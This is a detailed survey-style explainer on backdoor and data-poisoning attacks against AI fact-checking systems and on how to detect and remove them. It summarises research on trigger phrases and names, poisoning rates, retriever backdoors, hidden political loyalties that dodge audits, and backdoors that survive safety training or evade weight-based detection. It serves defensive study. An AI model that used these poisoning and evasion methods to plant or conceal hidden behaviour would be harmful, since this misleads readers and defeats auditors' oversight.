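Ordinary bias is harder to tell apart from a backdoor. A checker may treat claims about one politician unfairly because its training data was biased, and from the outside this can look the same as a backdoor triggered by the politician's name. Swapping the name for another in the same claim would expose either problem, but wouldn't show whether anyone had caused it deliberately. A sharp change limited to one name would be more suspicious than a mild bias that extends to the politician's whole party.

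Standard benchmarks may miss both. Suppose 10 of the 500 claims in AVeriTeC's development split mention the politician, and the checker used to get eight of them right but now gets two. Its overall accuracy falls by 1.2 points, well within the margin of error on a test of that size.

Evidence poisoning doesn't change the model, so deleting the planted documents restores the correct verdict, but a backdoor stays in the model regardless of the evidence it is given. Liu and colleagues sort attacks on fact-checkers by whether they target claims, evidence or matched claim-evidence pairs, so their scheme has no category for tampering with the model.

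### How training plants the rule

Planting a backdoor doesn't require an unusual training method. The attacker mixes malicious examples into the data, and ordinary training does the rest. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBackdoor*, write the total loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f'(x),y) + \lambda \sum_{(\tilde{x},y^{*})\in \hat{D}} \ell(f'(\tilde{x}),y^{*})$$

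Here $D$ is the set of clean examples, each with an input $x$ and its correct output $y$. $\hat{D}$ is the set of poisoned examples, each with a triggered input $\tilde{x}$ and the attacker's output $y^{*}$. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the poisoned examples count. The loss $\ell$ on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's output, so it is large when that probability is low.

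Suppose a training set has 3,000 claims, of which 1,830 are false and come with evidence refuting them. The attacker adds the same phrase to 30 of the false claims and changes their labels from "refuted" to "supported", so the poisoning rate is 1% of the training set. Before the model learns the phrase, it gives each false claim a 95% probability of "refuted" and a 5% probability of "supported". Each poisoned claim then has a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and with $\lambda = 1$ the 30 together contribute about 90.

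Training could reduce the loss on the 30 poisoned claims by making the model more likely to label any false claim "supported". If the probability of that label rose from 5% to 10% on every false claim, the loss on the poisoned claims would fall by about 21, but the loss on the 1,800 honest ones would rise by about 97, so training would work against this change. If the model instead learns that the phrase means "supported", and gives that label a probability of 95% on the poisoned claims, their loss drops from 90 to about 1.5. The loss on the honest claims stays the same because none of them contains the phrase. The model might also memorise the 30 claims individually, but the phrase is usually easier to learn because all of them share it.

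Because the poisoned claims still come with their refuting evidence, the model learns to disregard that evidence when the trigger phrase is present.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

The 30 claims in the example are a case of wrong-label poisoning. This method is efficient, but anyone who checks one of the claims against its evidence can see that the label is wrong. In correct-label poisoning, the attacker adds the phrase to true claims and keeps their "supported" labels. Each claim is then labeled correctly, and the only oddity is the repeated phrase.

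Correct-label poisoning needs more examples because the model can already classify these claims from the evidence, so learning the trigger phrase reduces the loss only slightly. If the model gives the right label a probability of 95%, 30 such claims contribute only about 1.5 to the loss, compared with about 90 for 30 mislabelled ones.

Raghuram and colleagues measured the difference on 6,920 short film reviews. They trained FLAN-T5-small, a language model with 80 million parameters, to label each review positive or negative, and used the word "seriously" as the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of negative reviews that the model labeled positive when the trigger was present.

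| Poisoning | Reviews poisoned | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | about 7 | about 41 |
| Wrong label | about 17 | over 95 |
| Correct label | about 36 | 10 |
| Correct label | about 108 | 50 |
| Correct label | 181 | 91 |

Seventeen mislabelled reviews were enough, or 0.5% of the negative reviews and about 0.25% of the whole training set. The same number of mislabelled claims may not be enough for a fact-checker, since judging the tone of a short review is much easier than comparing a claim with several pages of evidence.

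The backdoor was also sensitive to wording and position. With correct-label poisoning and a three-word phrase at the end of each review, the ASR was 99%. It fell to 35% when the phrase appeared at a random point in the review, and to 21% when only one of the three words remained. Replacing one word with a synonym sometimes made little difference, but one synonym reduced the ASR to 16%. Slightly rewording a claim when reposting it could easily disable such a trigger.

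The attack was also less effective on other kinds of text. In a version of the model about ten times larger, the ASR was 99.6% on the same kind of short review but only 35% to 37% on longer film reviews and on reviews of products and businesses. A trigger planted through FEVER's short artificial claims might likewise work less well on real social-media posts.

### Rare words, styles and names

A trigger can be almost any feature a model can recognise. The benchmark *ToxScreen* (2026) includes models that respond to a single word, a longer phrase, the slang of young internet users or a politician's name. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes more unusual triggers, such as several short strings spread over a conversation. In one case the trigger is further training, so the behaviour appears only after a customer has adapted the model.

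A rare word makes a reliable trigger because it rarely appears by accident, but it looks odd in a claim. An ordinary phrase or a writing style blends in better, though someone still has to add it to the claim. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker activates from common words that users activate unknowingly, and links the second kind to propaganda and misinformation.

A name or topic would suit a propagandist as a trigger because ordinary questions can activate it. If the trigger is a minister's name, a journalist activates the backdoor by asking whether the minister took a bribe. The attacker doesn't have to write the claim, follow it as it spreads or know that anyone has checked it.

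Models can learn names as triggers quite easily. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used "Trump" as the trigger in a task that labels film reviews positive or negative, and poisoned 1% of the training examples. Four types of model then gave the attacker's label to at least 99.96% of triggered reviews, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by at most 1.2 points. However, the researchers always replaced a review's first word with the name, in both training and testing. Names in real claims can appear anywhere, and results from Raghuram and colleagues suggest that position can matter a lot.

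Names are also crude triggers for a verdict. A checker that refuted every claim about the minister would reject accurate praise as well as true and false accusations, and the minister's supporters would soon complain too. A propagandist would want a narrower trigger, such as accusations of bribery against the minister.

Song and colleagues built something close to this by using the content of a claim as the trigger, so the attacker does not have to insert anything into the text that users supply. Their method extracts the claims from each training text and groups similar ones. The attacker picks a group, reverses the labels of its texts and copies them 10 or 15 times to give them more weight. Additional training also moves texts that make similar claims closer together in the model's internal representation. On the COVID-19 news data, a version without this additional training still changed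 the label of 82% of targeted test items, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.0%.

The attack needs existing examples of the targeted claim, so it would work better for long-running falsehoods than for new ones. The detectors judged each text without looking up evidence.

### Ways into a fact-checker's training

How much damage an attacker can do depends on which parts of the training data they control. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares three levels of access to a judge model, a language model that scores the answers of other models. An attacker who could only publish text for the developers to collect raised their own model's scores by 20%. A malicious annotator had more access and could choose inputs and labels, but not which examples the developers used. An attacker who controlled the entire process raised the average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

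Crowd-labelling gives workers this middle level of access. Raghuram and colleagues note that a single worker could supply the roughly 1% of examples that some attacks need. That would be about 31 claims for AVeriTeC, but more than 1,800 for a dataset the size of FEVER, and one person could hardly add that many unnoticed. Having several people label each claim would help against poisoned examples with wrong labels, but not against those with correct labels.

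Many training claims come from archives of past fact-checks, as AVeriTeC's do. An outsider can't normally choose the verdicts in such an archive but can influence what professionals check. Someone could spread many false posts about a subject, all containing the same distinctive phrase, and fact-checkers would correctly label them false. A model trained on the archive might then associate the phrase with "refuted", which would be correct-label poisoning. The attacker could later use the phrase to discredit a true report. Getting false claims accepted this way would be harder, because the attacker would need many true claims that contain the phrase and that fact-checkers think are worth checking. Nobody seems to have tested either version.

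A backdoor could also come from a downloaded base model. Zhang and colleagues trained new output layers on their backdoored models for unrelated tasks, as a customer might, and left the rest of each model unchanged. Part of the backdoor survived, and the trigger name still had a strong effect. In a task with 14 categories, one model put 99.88% of texts containing the name under "animal". Such strange errors could also give the attacker away, and Zhang and colleagues developed a way to reduce them.

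An attacker might also poison the base model's original training data, which developers collect largely from the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, found that about 250 malicious documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. The number barely changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. If that holds more widely, the poisoning rate is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because a larger dataset doesn't require more poisoned documents.

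The main backdoor in that study only made the model produce gibberish. Changing the verdict on a claim while leaving the rest of the answer sensible is a more complex behaviour, and it would have to survive the training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. The study shows that planting a simple rule takes only 250 documents, but it does not establish what it would take to control a fact-checker.

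A contractor who prepares the fine-tuning data, the examples used to adapt a finished model, can plant a backdoor more easily. Li and colleagues uploaded poisoned examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make models recommend a particular brand. With 200 poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the ASR on GPT-4o was 99.85%. On GPT-4o-mini, 10 poisoned examples produced an ASR of 47%. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the complete attack took about 21 minutes and cost less than a dollar.

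### Triggers in the search for evidence

The model that gives the verdict isn't the only place for a backdoor. A retriever also learns from examples, in its case queries paired with relevant passages. An attacker who poisons those pairs can teach it to put queries containing a trigger close to the attacker's passages. In the notation used earlier, a planted passage $T'$ should meet two conditions:

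$$S(Q \oplus t, T') > S(Q \oplus t, T_k)$$

$$S(Q, T') < S(Q, T_k)$$

where $T_k$ is again the last honest passage to make the list. The planted passage appears among the results when the query contains the trigger and stays out of them otherwise.

*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammatical errors as the trigger. Many people make such errors when they type a query, so they would unknowingly receive the attacker's passages. The errors are still rare enough that the planted passages don't turn up in every search.

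An attacker can get much the same effect without changing the retriever. BadRAG and Phantom, two attacks from 2024, adjust the text of a planted passage until its embedding is close to those of queries that contain the trigger and far from those of other queries. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes another attack of this type, which had a high success rate with very few poisoned entries and no training. Strictly speaking, these attacks are evidence poisoning, because they don't change any model. But like a backdoor, the planted passages wouldn't show up in an auditor's ordinary tests.

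The attacks on fact-checkers in the previous section mostly needed new passages for each claim. A single passage that is retrieved whenever a query names a certain person could affect many claims, but it would be less persuasive on each, because a general attack on someone's critics doesn't answer a specific allegation. An attacker would probably do best to combine the two approaches, using a few general passages for everyday queries and tailored ones for the most important claims.

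Some systems use a language model to reorder the retrieved documents before another model reads them. Tong and colleagues planted a backdoor in a reordering model by poisoning 10% of its training data, and the model then ranked the poisoned document first 97% of the time. A checker that reads only five documents would be vulnerable, though an attacker who controls a tenth of the training data is already very powerful.

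### Rumour detectors, false statements and slanted summaries

Several experiments have tested backdoors on tasks close to fact-checking. Jin and colleagues attacked rumour detectors, which judge a post partly by the tree of replies beneath it. The trigger was a set of extra replies attached to influential posts in the tree. They added triggers to 5% of the training trees outside the target class and changed those trees' labels. Across five detectors and three datasets, the attack success rate ranged from 68% to 100% and was above 86% in all but one case. Accuracy on clean data never fell by more than 3.6 points.

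The attack is less practical than it looks from those figures. At test time, the extra replies equalled 20% of the posts in the tree, which would be about 50 replies for the average 251-post tree in one of the datasets. The replies were also lists of numbers generated to fool the detector, and Jin and colleagues leave writing them as sensible comments to future work. When they used numbers copied from other posts, the ASR fell below 2%. They showed that these detectors can learn a backdoor, but nobody has shown that a group of fake accounts could activate it.

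An earlier test in *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) added bright pixels to between 10% and 70% of the training examples for a detector that uses both text and images. Few outsiders could tamper with that much of the data.

Li and colleagues tested whether a trigger could make language models falsely state that McDonald's is a famous AI company. They added 10 to 200 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. The table shows the percentage of triggered questions that produced the false statement.

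| Poisoned examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.5 | 60.8 | 13.1 |
| 50 | 90.2 | 100 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 95.3 | 100 | 43.7 |
| 200 | 98.3 | 100 | 63.1 |

Fifty poisoned examples were enough for Mistral, but in Qwen, a model of about the same size, they produced the false statement less than a quarter of the time. An estimate of how many examples it would take to plant a backdoor in a fact-checker could therefore be far off if it came from a single model.

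A backdoor could also affect the justification. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors*, trained a news summariser to write more positive summaries whenever an article contained a chosen name. They rewarded the summariser for staying close to the real summary and, when the name appeared, for a positive tone as judged by another model. Across 15 triggers, the average positivity score rose from 0.41 to between 0.49 and 0.70, while a standard measure of word overlap with the real summary fell by at most about 2.5 points from roughly 42. Invented names worked as well as famous ones, so an attacker could plant a trigger for a candidate who is still unknown to the public.

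Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this type of slant is possible only when a task has several acceptable answers. A false claim has only one correct verdict, so a backdoor that changes the verdict produces an identifiable error. Justifications can vary much more, so the checker might correctly label an accusation "refuted" or "supported" but write about the politician in a way that leaves readers with the opposite impression. Benchmarks that compare only verdicts wouldn't detect the change.

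But word overlap is a weak test of accuracy. In one pair of summaries, the price a company paid for a business was undisclosed in the normal version but £1.5 billion in the slanted one. That figure was apparently invented, which a reader could discover by opening the source.

### Would a trigger outweigh the evidence?

A limited search found no published test of a backdoor in a fact-checker that reads retrieved evidence. Qazi and colleagues poisoned a verifier's training evidence (see the previous section) but used no trigger. The claim that such a fact-checker could carry a backdoor is therefore an inference from related tasks.

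The judge models are probably the best comparison. Like a checker, a judge compares one text with other material, and Tong and colleagues describe a training format that includes a reference answer and a scoring guide. Poisoning 1% of the training data with a single-token trigger still tripled the attacker's score. They also poisoned 10% of the training data of a model that screens prompts for toxic content, which then passed 83% or 89% of toxic prompts as safe (the paper gives both figures). In both cases, the model had enough information to give the right answer.

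The way a backdoor forms also suggests that evidence wouldn't reliably protect against it. If the attacker's training examples pair false claims with the evidence that refutes them, the model learns to return "supported" despite such evidence when the trigger is present. This argument is weaker for correct-label poisoning, in which the evidence and the trigger always point to the same verdict. Because the two never conflict in the poisoned examples, clear contrary evidence might well override the trigger.

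The length of the input could be a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues tried to make a 14-billion-parameter model recommend acceptance for any scientific paper that contained a trigger. Even when half of the training examples were poisoned, the attack succeeded only 56% of the time, and that was with a model that had first learned to review papers normally. They suggest that the length of the papers diluted the trigger. A checker that reads a short claim and five brief passages should be more vulnerable than one that reads five full web pages.

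An agentic checker may lose the trigger before it reaches a verdict, because a language model that turns a claim into sub-questions will usually drop an odd phrase or a distinctive style. DEFAME, for instance, also summarises its search results before reasoning about them. Rewording the claim offers little protection if the checker also passes the original to the final step. A name used as a trigger would nearly always survive, since the checker can't search for evidence about a person without naming them.

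Retrieved evidence creates another problem for an attacker who uses a name as the trigger. Articles about one minister often mention others, so the name could appear in the evidence for claims about different people and change those verdicts too. The attacker could train the model to respond only when the name is in the claim, but this rule is more complicated and would probably need more training examples. An attacker using a rare phrase could put it on a planted web page instead of in the claim. The page wouldn't need to contain convincing evidence, but it would still have to reach the top search results.

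The inference therefore seems fairly strong for a checker that searches once, reads short passages and uses a verdict model trained on outside data. It is much weaker for an agentic checker built on a major company's unmodified model. Researchers could test it directly without much difficulty by training an open model on AVeriTeC with 31 poisoned claims, using a phrase as the trigger in one version and a name in another. They would then measure the ASR separately for claims with strong contrary evidence, weak evidence and none at all. If the backdoor worked only where evidence was weak or missing, it would add little to what an attacker can already do by planting documents.

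## Finding and removing a backdoor

### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

An accuracy test can expose a backdoor only if some of the test claims happen to contain the trigger. Suppose that one claim in 10,000 does. The probability that a random set of $n$ claims includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

This chance is about 9.5% for a test of 1,000 claims and under 5% for one the size of AVeriTeC's 500-claim development split. A developer would need about 30,000 claims to raise it to 95%.

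Even if a test contained the trigger, the testers would probably miss the backdoor, because a checker with 75% accuracy gets about 250 of 1,000 claims wrong anyway, and one more error would not stand out.

Searching a suspect model's unprompted writing for odd topics doesn't help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. Even that text would not have triggered it, because it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone.

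### Searching the training data

A developer who has the training data can look for words that appear with one label suspiciously often. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, give each word or phrase $a$ a score for each label $y$:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid a) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1-p(y))/n}}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of all training examples with that label, $n$ is the number of examples that contain the phrase, and $\hat{p}(y \mid a)$ is the label's share among those $n$. A high score means the link between the phrase and the label is unlikely to be due to chance.

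For example, a training set might have 3,000 claims, 25% of them labelled "supported". If an attacker's phrase appears in 30 claims, all with that label, the phrase's score is 0.75/√(0.25 × 0.75/30), or about 9.5. The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are correct, so it can also detect poisoning that uses correct labels.

Ordinary words can score just as high. In a set where 61% of all claims are refuted, if "vaccine" appears in 200 claims and 190 of them are refuted, its score is about 9.9. This happens in real natural language inference data, where words like "nobody" and "never" appear with the label "contradiction" so often that models learn to rely on them.

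They tested the search on four datasets by discarding every training example that contained an extreme outlier. This removed all the poisoned examples whose trigger was a rare word or an inserted sentence. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the search missed at most about 1% of the poisoned examples on three datasets, but 26% on the fourth. It also discarded up to 26.5% of the clean examples. The attacker in these tests poisoned 20% of the training set, which makes a trigger unusually easy to spot. At that rate, the phrase in the 3,000-claim example would score about 28, even allowing for the extra "supported" labels.

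*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a step that helps separate triggers from harmless words. The method lists every word, phrase, sentence structure and style that occurs in more than 0.5% of the training examples. It then trains a model on the data, adds each candidate to examples that lack it, and counts how often the model switches to one particular label. If the model switches on at least 85% of those examples, the method deletes all training examples with that candidate and retrains the model. Inserting "vaccine" into a true claim about taxes should change the verdict far less often, so the method probably wouldn't flag the word.

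Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger, this method cut the average attack success rate (ASR) on triggered texts from 93.4% to 11.2%, while accuracy on clean text fell by less than a percentage point. It also worked when only 1% of the training examples were malicious. But the 0.5% cut-off could miss backdoors planted with fewer examples. Raghuram and colleagues planted one with mislabelled examples that made up about 0.25% of the training set. A lower cut-off would catch many of these backdoors but leave more candidates to test.

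A language model can also read the training data and flag suspicious examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried this on data for models that secretly favoured one politician. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each dataset. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest concern rating were malicious. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three was. These malicious conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, and a wrong label on an ordinary claim would be much harder to spot.

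### Reading the trigger from the weights

Someone who downloads a finished model gets its weights but rarely its training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, describes a way to read part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method is based on the idea that training a model to respond to a particular word must change how it processes that word.

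Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one matrix of weights in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted model with the same origin. Let $x_k$ be the list of numbers that represents token $k$ when it reaches that matrix. The size of the change for that token is

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone doesn't work, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two clean models' rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore repeats the measurement on several clean fine-tuned models and calculates

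$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. If a token averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in clean models but measures 5 in the suspect, it scores 6. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But none of the tests used a model with more than about half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts. An attacker who knows the scoring formula can train the model to keep the trigger's score low. In a test of two such backdoors, the method recovered neither trigger, and both backdoors still worked every time.

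Some backdoors may be impossible to find. The paper cites proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. Those proofs don't cover attackers who must plant the backdoor through training examples, which is the more likely case for a fact-checker.

Finding a trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When the researcher restored the original value of every weight the method had examined, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly reports that in models that switch language when given a trigger, the internal features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the response. Blocking claims that contain the recovered word may not be enough either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the same behaviour.

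### ToxScreen's search for unknown triggers

*ToxScreen*, the July 2026 benchmark, gives the auditor the model's weights and the kind of misbehaviour to look for, but no training data and no clean model for comparison. It contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, and others adopt a negative tone, either in general or towards one person. The models most like a manipulated fact-checker label harmful prompts "safe".

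The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into some 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often they produced the misbehaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 test configurations and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's internals to optimise a phrase never found the trigger, but did find general-purpose phrases that made the model misbehave, much like the universal triggers in the previous section.

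The researchers made the token search much easier by including the trigger among the candidates and inserting each candidate in the position used in training. A real auditor could try every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but trying every two-token phrase would mean testing 2.5 billion.

A trigger can be hard to identify in a fragile model because many other inputs also cause errors. In one of the safety classifiers, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, the trigger ranked 23rd. A fact-checker that changes its verdict after many harmless rewordings would be hard to audit for the same reason.

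Names and topics are the hardest triggers to recover. One set of models turned negative whenever a conversation concerned Elon Musk, with no special word added. *ToxScreen* calls this its stealthiest attack, because a token search can't expose it unless the auditor already suspects that Musk is the trigger. When the researchers planted a trigger based on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, with success rates of up to 97%. A search could therefore identify the group of names but not the one the attacker had chosen. A token search also has no obvious way to represent a writing style, and the researchers leave triggers that don't fit into a few tokens to future work.

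They did find one warning sign that takes little compute to check. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points between backdoored models and clean ones trained in the same way, while average accuracy over four tests hardly changed. However, an auditor needs a matching clean model to notice the difference, and auditors in the benchmark's setting don't have one.

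### Comparing paired claims

Outsiders can usually see only a checker's answers. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that asking a model whether it has a hidden loyalty is nearly useless. They tried direct questions and four other fixed techniques on models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The detection rate was zero when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured. When the auditor did know, the rate ranged from zero to 17%, depending on the model and technique.

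Swapping names worked better, but only for an auditor who already knew both the politician and the circumstances that activated the loyalty. In one model, the hidden behaviour appeared in 18% of tests for the favoured politician and 4% to 8% of tests for four others.

A tester could adapt this to a fact-checker by writing 200 false accusations about invented events, each with a short set of passages that refutes it. One version of each accusation names minister A, and the other names minister B, who is equally well known. The tester makes the same swap in the passages, so that the evidence is equally strong for both. The correct verdict is always "refuted". Suppose the results are:

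| | B's version refuted | B's version supported |
|---|---|---|
| A's version refuted | 150 | 6 |
| A's version supported | 32 | 12 |

The checker is right on 78% of the claims about A and 91% of those about B. In 162 pairs, both versions received the same verdict, so those pairs provide no evidence about the effect of the name. In the other 38, the verdicts differed. If the differences were random, the checker should accept each minister as guilty in about 19 of these pairs, but the split was 32 to 6. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about once in 41,000 tests.

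To test a suspected phrase with the same design, the tester adds it to one version of each claim and an ordinary phrase of the same length to the other. If the checker always searches the live web, the comparison is weaker, because the tester can't make the evidence about two real people identical.

This test could still miss a narrow trigger. If the backdoor responds only to bribery accusations against A, and 4 of the 200 claims are about bribery, it can affect at most four pairs, which is well within chance. Testing 200 pairs for every combination of 500 politicians and 50 kinds of accusation would take 5 million pairs. Lamerton and Roger reach the same conclusion about their own models, and suggest that auditors start with the most plausible names and circumstances.

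### Retraining and removal

Further training may not remove a backdoor that a developer can't find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) was an influential test of this. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some backdoors in that study survived several kinds of safety training. One kind was adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. It sometimes seemed to teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

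More recent results suggest that ordinary retraining removes most but not all of a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted backdoors in three programming models and then trained them further on clean examples. The share of triggered inputs that produced the malicious command fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for completing tasks, left this share almost unchanged. If a fact-checker kept a 20% rate, an attacker who posted five differently worded versions of a claim could expect about one to get through. The study also found that attackers can prepare a backdoor to better survive retraining.

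Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. They first trained the suspect model on a set of science questions alongside ordinary questions. They then made it unlearn the science questions by pushing its internal representations of them in the opposite direction, while continuing to train it on the ordinary ones. Unlearning the science questions apparently disrupts the backdoor too, though they barely explain why.

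The table compares the percentage of triggered inputs that still produced the attacker's response. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with a clean model's before retraining, and Locphylax installs known triggers and then unlearns them.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.6 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Fine-Mixing | 27.8 | 27.1 | 35.1 |
| Locphylax | 13.3 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
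| BackFlush | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than two points, although the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. BackFlush combines unlearning with retraining on clean questions, but the comparison doesn't include clean retraining alone. Zhan and colleagues achieved a large reduction that way, so it's unclear how much the unlearning adds. The triggers were typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns. A trigger such as a politician's name or a broad topic might be harder to remove.

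BackFlush can also test whether a model has a backdoor by checking how easily the model learns a new one. This test needs a clean model for comparison, but the removal procedure doesn't. A developer could therefore run the removal procedure on every downloaded model, as long as the checker remained accurate afterwards.

Huang and colleagues tested a related method on more varied triggers, including place names, languages and a formal writing style. They installed a backdoor with a known trigger in a model that already had an unknown one, then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56% of the time. The training then removed nearly all the rest, although one model's internals still showed traces of the original trigger. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, installing the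 new one erased only about 36% of them.

Deleting parts of the network is less promising. *ToxScreen* found that removing 90% of the model components it tested strengthened the backdoors that slanted a model's tone and reduced the model's general knowledge to the level of guessing.

### A planted rule or a learned slant

If a paired test shows a checker accepting more false accusations against minister A than against minister B, the cause could be a backdoor or ordinary bias. Such bias could arise, for example, if the training archive contained many true accusations against A.

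A broad slant is comparatively easy to find. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that it appears without a trigger, so evaluators can expose it by asking about many politically sensitive subjects.

But how far an effect spreads is only weak evidence of whether someone planted it. The Biden trigger in *ToxScreen* spread to politicians from both parties, so a planted rule can look broad. Lamerton and Roger found that the spread depended on the training examples. A model trained only on examples of the desired loyalty also acted for the wrong politician in 19% of test conversations. Adding examples in which the model should not act for other politicians cut the figure to 1% or less. A slant that nobody planted can also be narrow if one minister happens to dominate the archive.

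The training data may settle the question. Thirty claims about A with labels that contradict their evidence, all from the same contractor, would strongly suggest tampering. If the labels are correct, the data may not help, because deliberately selecting true accusations against A would produce the same data as using an archive that happened to contain them. The developer would then have to find out who chose the claims and why.

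A wrong verdict on whether A took a bribe does the reader the same harm whatever caused it, but the cause matters more to the developer. Adding balanced examples may correct an accidental slant. After deliberate tampering, the developer should also distrust everything else from the same source, since it may contain other triggers.

The cause can also matter to readers when the trigger is a secret phrase, because an attacker can save the phrase for the last days before an election. The attacker has less control over timing when the trigger is a politician's name, since ordinary questions activate it every day. The developer can correct the unequal treatment, or stop the checker from judging claims about A, without first proving that anyone planted a backdoor.

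## Defences against adversarial claims and planted evidence

A fact-checker with no backdoor can still give the wrong verdict when an attacker rewords the claim or plants evidence. A robust verdict is one that stays the same under rewordings that keep the claim's meaning and under a stated number of false documents. The verdict on a claim $C$ is robust to $m$ false documents if

$$f(C', K \cup A) = f(C, K)$$

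for every rewording $C'$ that asserts the same thing as $C$, and for every set $A$ of at most $m$ false documents. Here $K$ is the original knowledge base and $f$ is the checker.

The number of planted documents matters because an attacker who plants enough of them can crowd out all the genuine evidence. Robustness also differs from accuracy. A program that always answered "refuted" would be perfectly robust, but right on only 61% of the claims in AVeriTeC's development split. A test can find a rewording that changes a verdict, but it can't prove that the verdict is robust, because nobody can try every rewording.

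In their 2025 survey, Liu and colleagues found defences for only 13 of 53 published attacks: 10 of the 38 on claims, 2 of the 13 on evidence, and 1 of the 2 that alter both. Eight of the defences they list address the same attack, a set of test pairs that exposes biases in FEVER. They did not count general-purpose filters such as TrustRAG, which developers can also add to a fact-checker.

### Cleaning up the claim

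The simplest defence is to convert look-alike letters from other alphabets into ordinary ones before doing anything else. A lookup table is enough, and it usually restores the original text exactly. Digits used as letters are harder to fix, and so are misspellings. A rule that turns "M3xican" into "Mexican" might also damage "G7", and a spelling corrector could change an unusual surname into a common word.

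Liu and colleagues list no defence against character-level attacks on claims. Such a defence could bring only a small gain for checkers that search the web, since Ou and colleagues found spelling changes much less effective than DECEIVE-AFC's rewordings.

A checker could also restate the claim as atomic propositions, like the atoms in AtomEval, and search for those. This would remove most double negatives, nested clauses and irrelevant background, but it can't restore what the attacker has left out. If a claim mentions only "the species", the restated version won't name the Malaysian plover. Dropping words like "reportedly" can change the claim, so the checker would also need a way to handle them.

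Restating claims to defend against adversarial ones is still mostly a proposal. The nearest evidence comes from HiSS, which splits each claim into smaller ones. The DECEIVE-AFC attack succeeded less often against HiSS than against DEFAME, but about as often against HiSS as against LEMMA, which doesn't split claims. The three systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether splitting helps.

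Ou and colleagues proposed two further defences but tested neither. One is to check how the system has interpreted the claim, and which queries it has written, before it uses the results. The other is to train the model on original claims paired with their adversarial versions.

Researchers have tested some training methods on older models. In FEVER, phrases like "did not" appear mostly in refuted claims, so a model can learn to answer "refuted" without reading the evidence. Liu and colleagues describe a remedy that reweights the training examples to weaken this link. The reweighting raised BERT's accuracy by 3.3 points on a test set without the bias.

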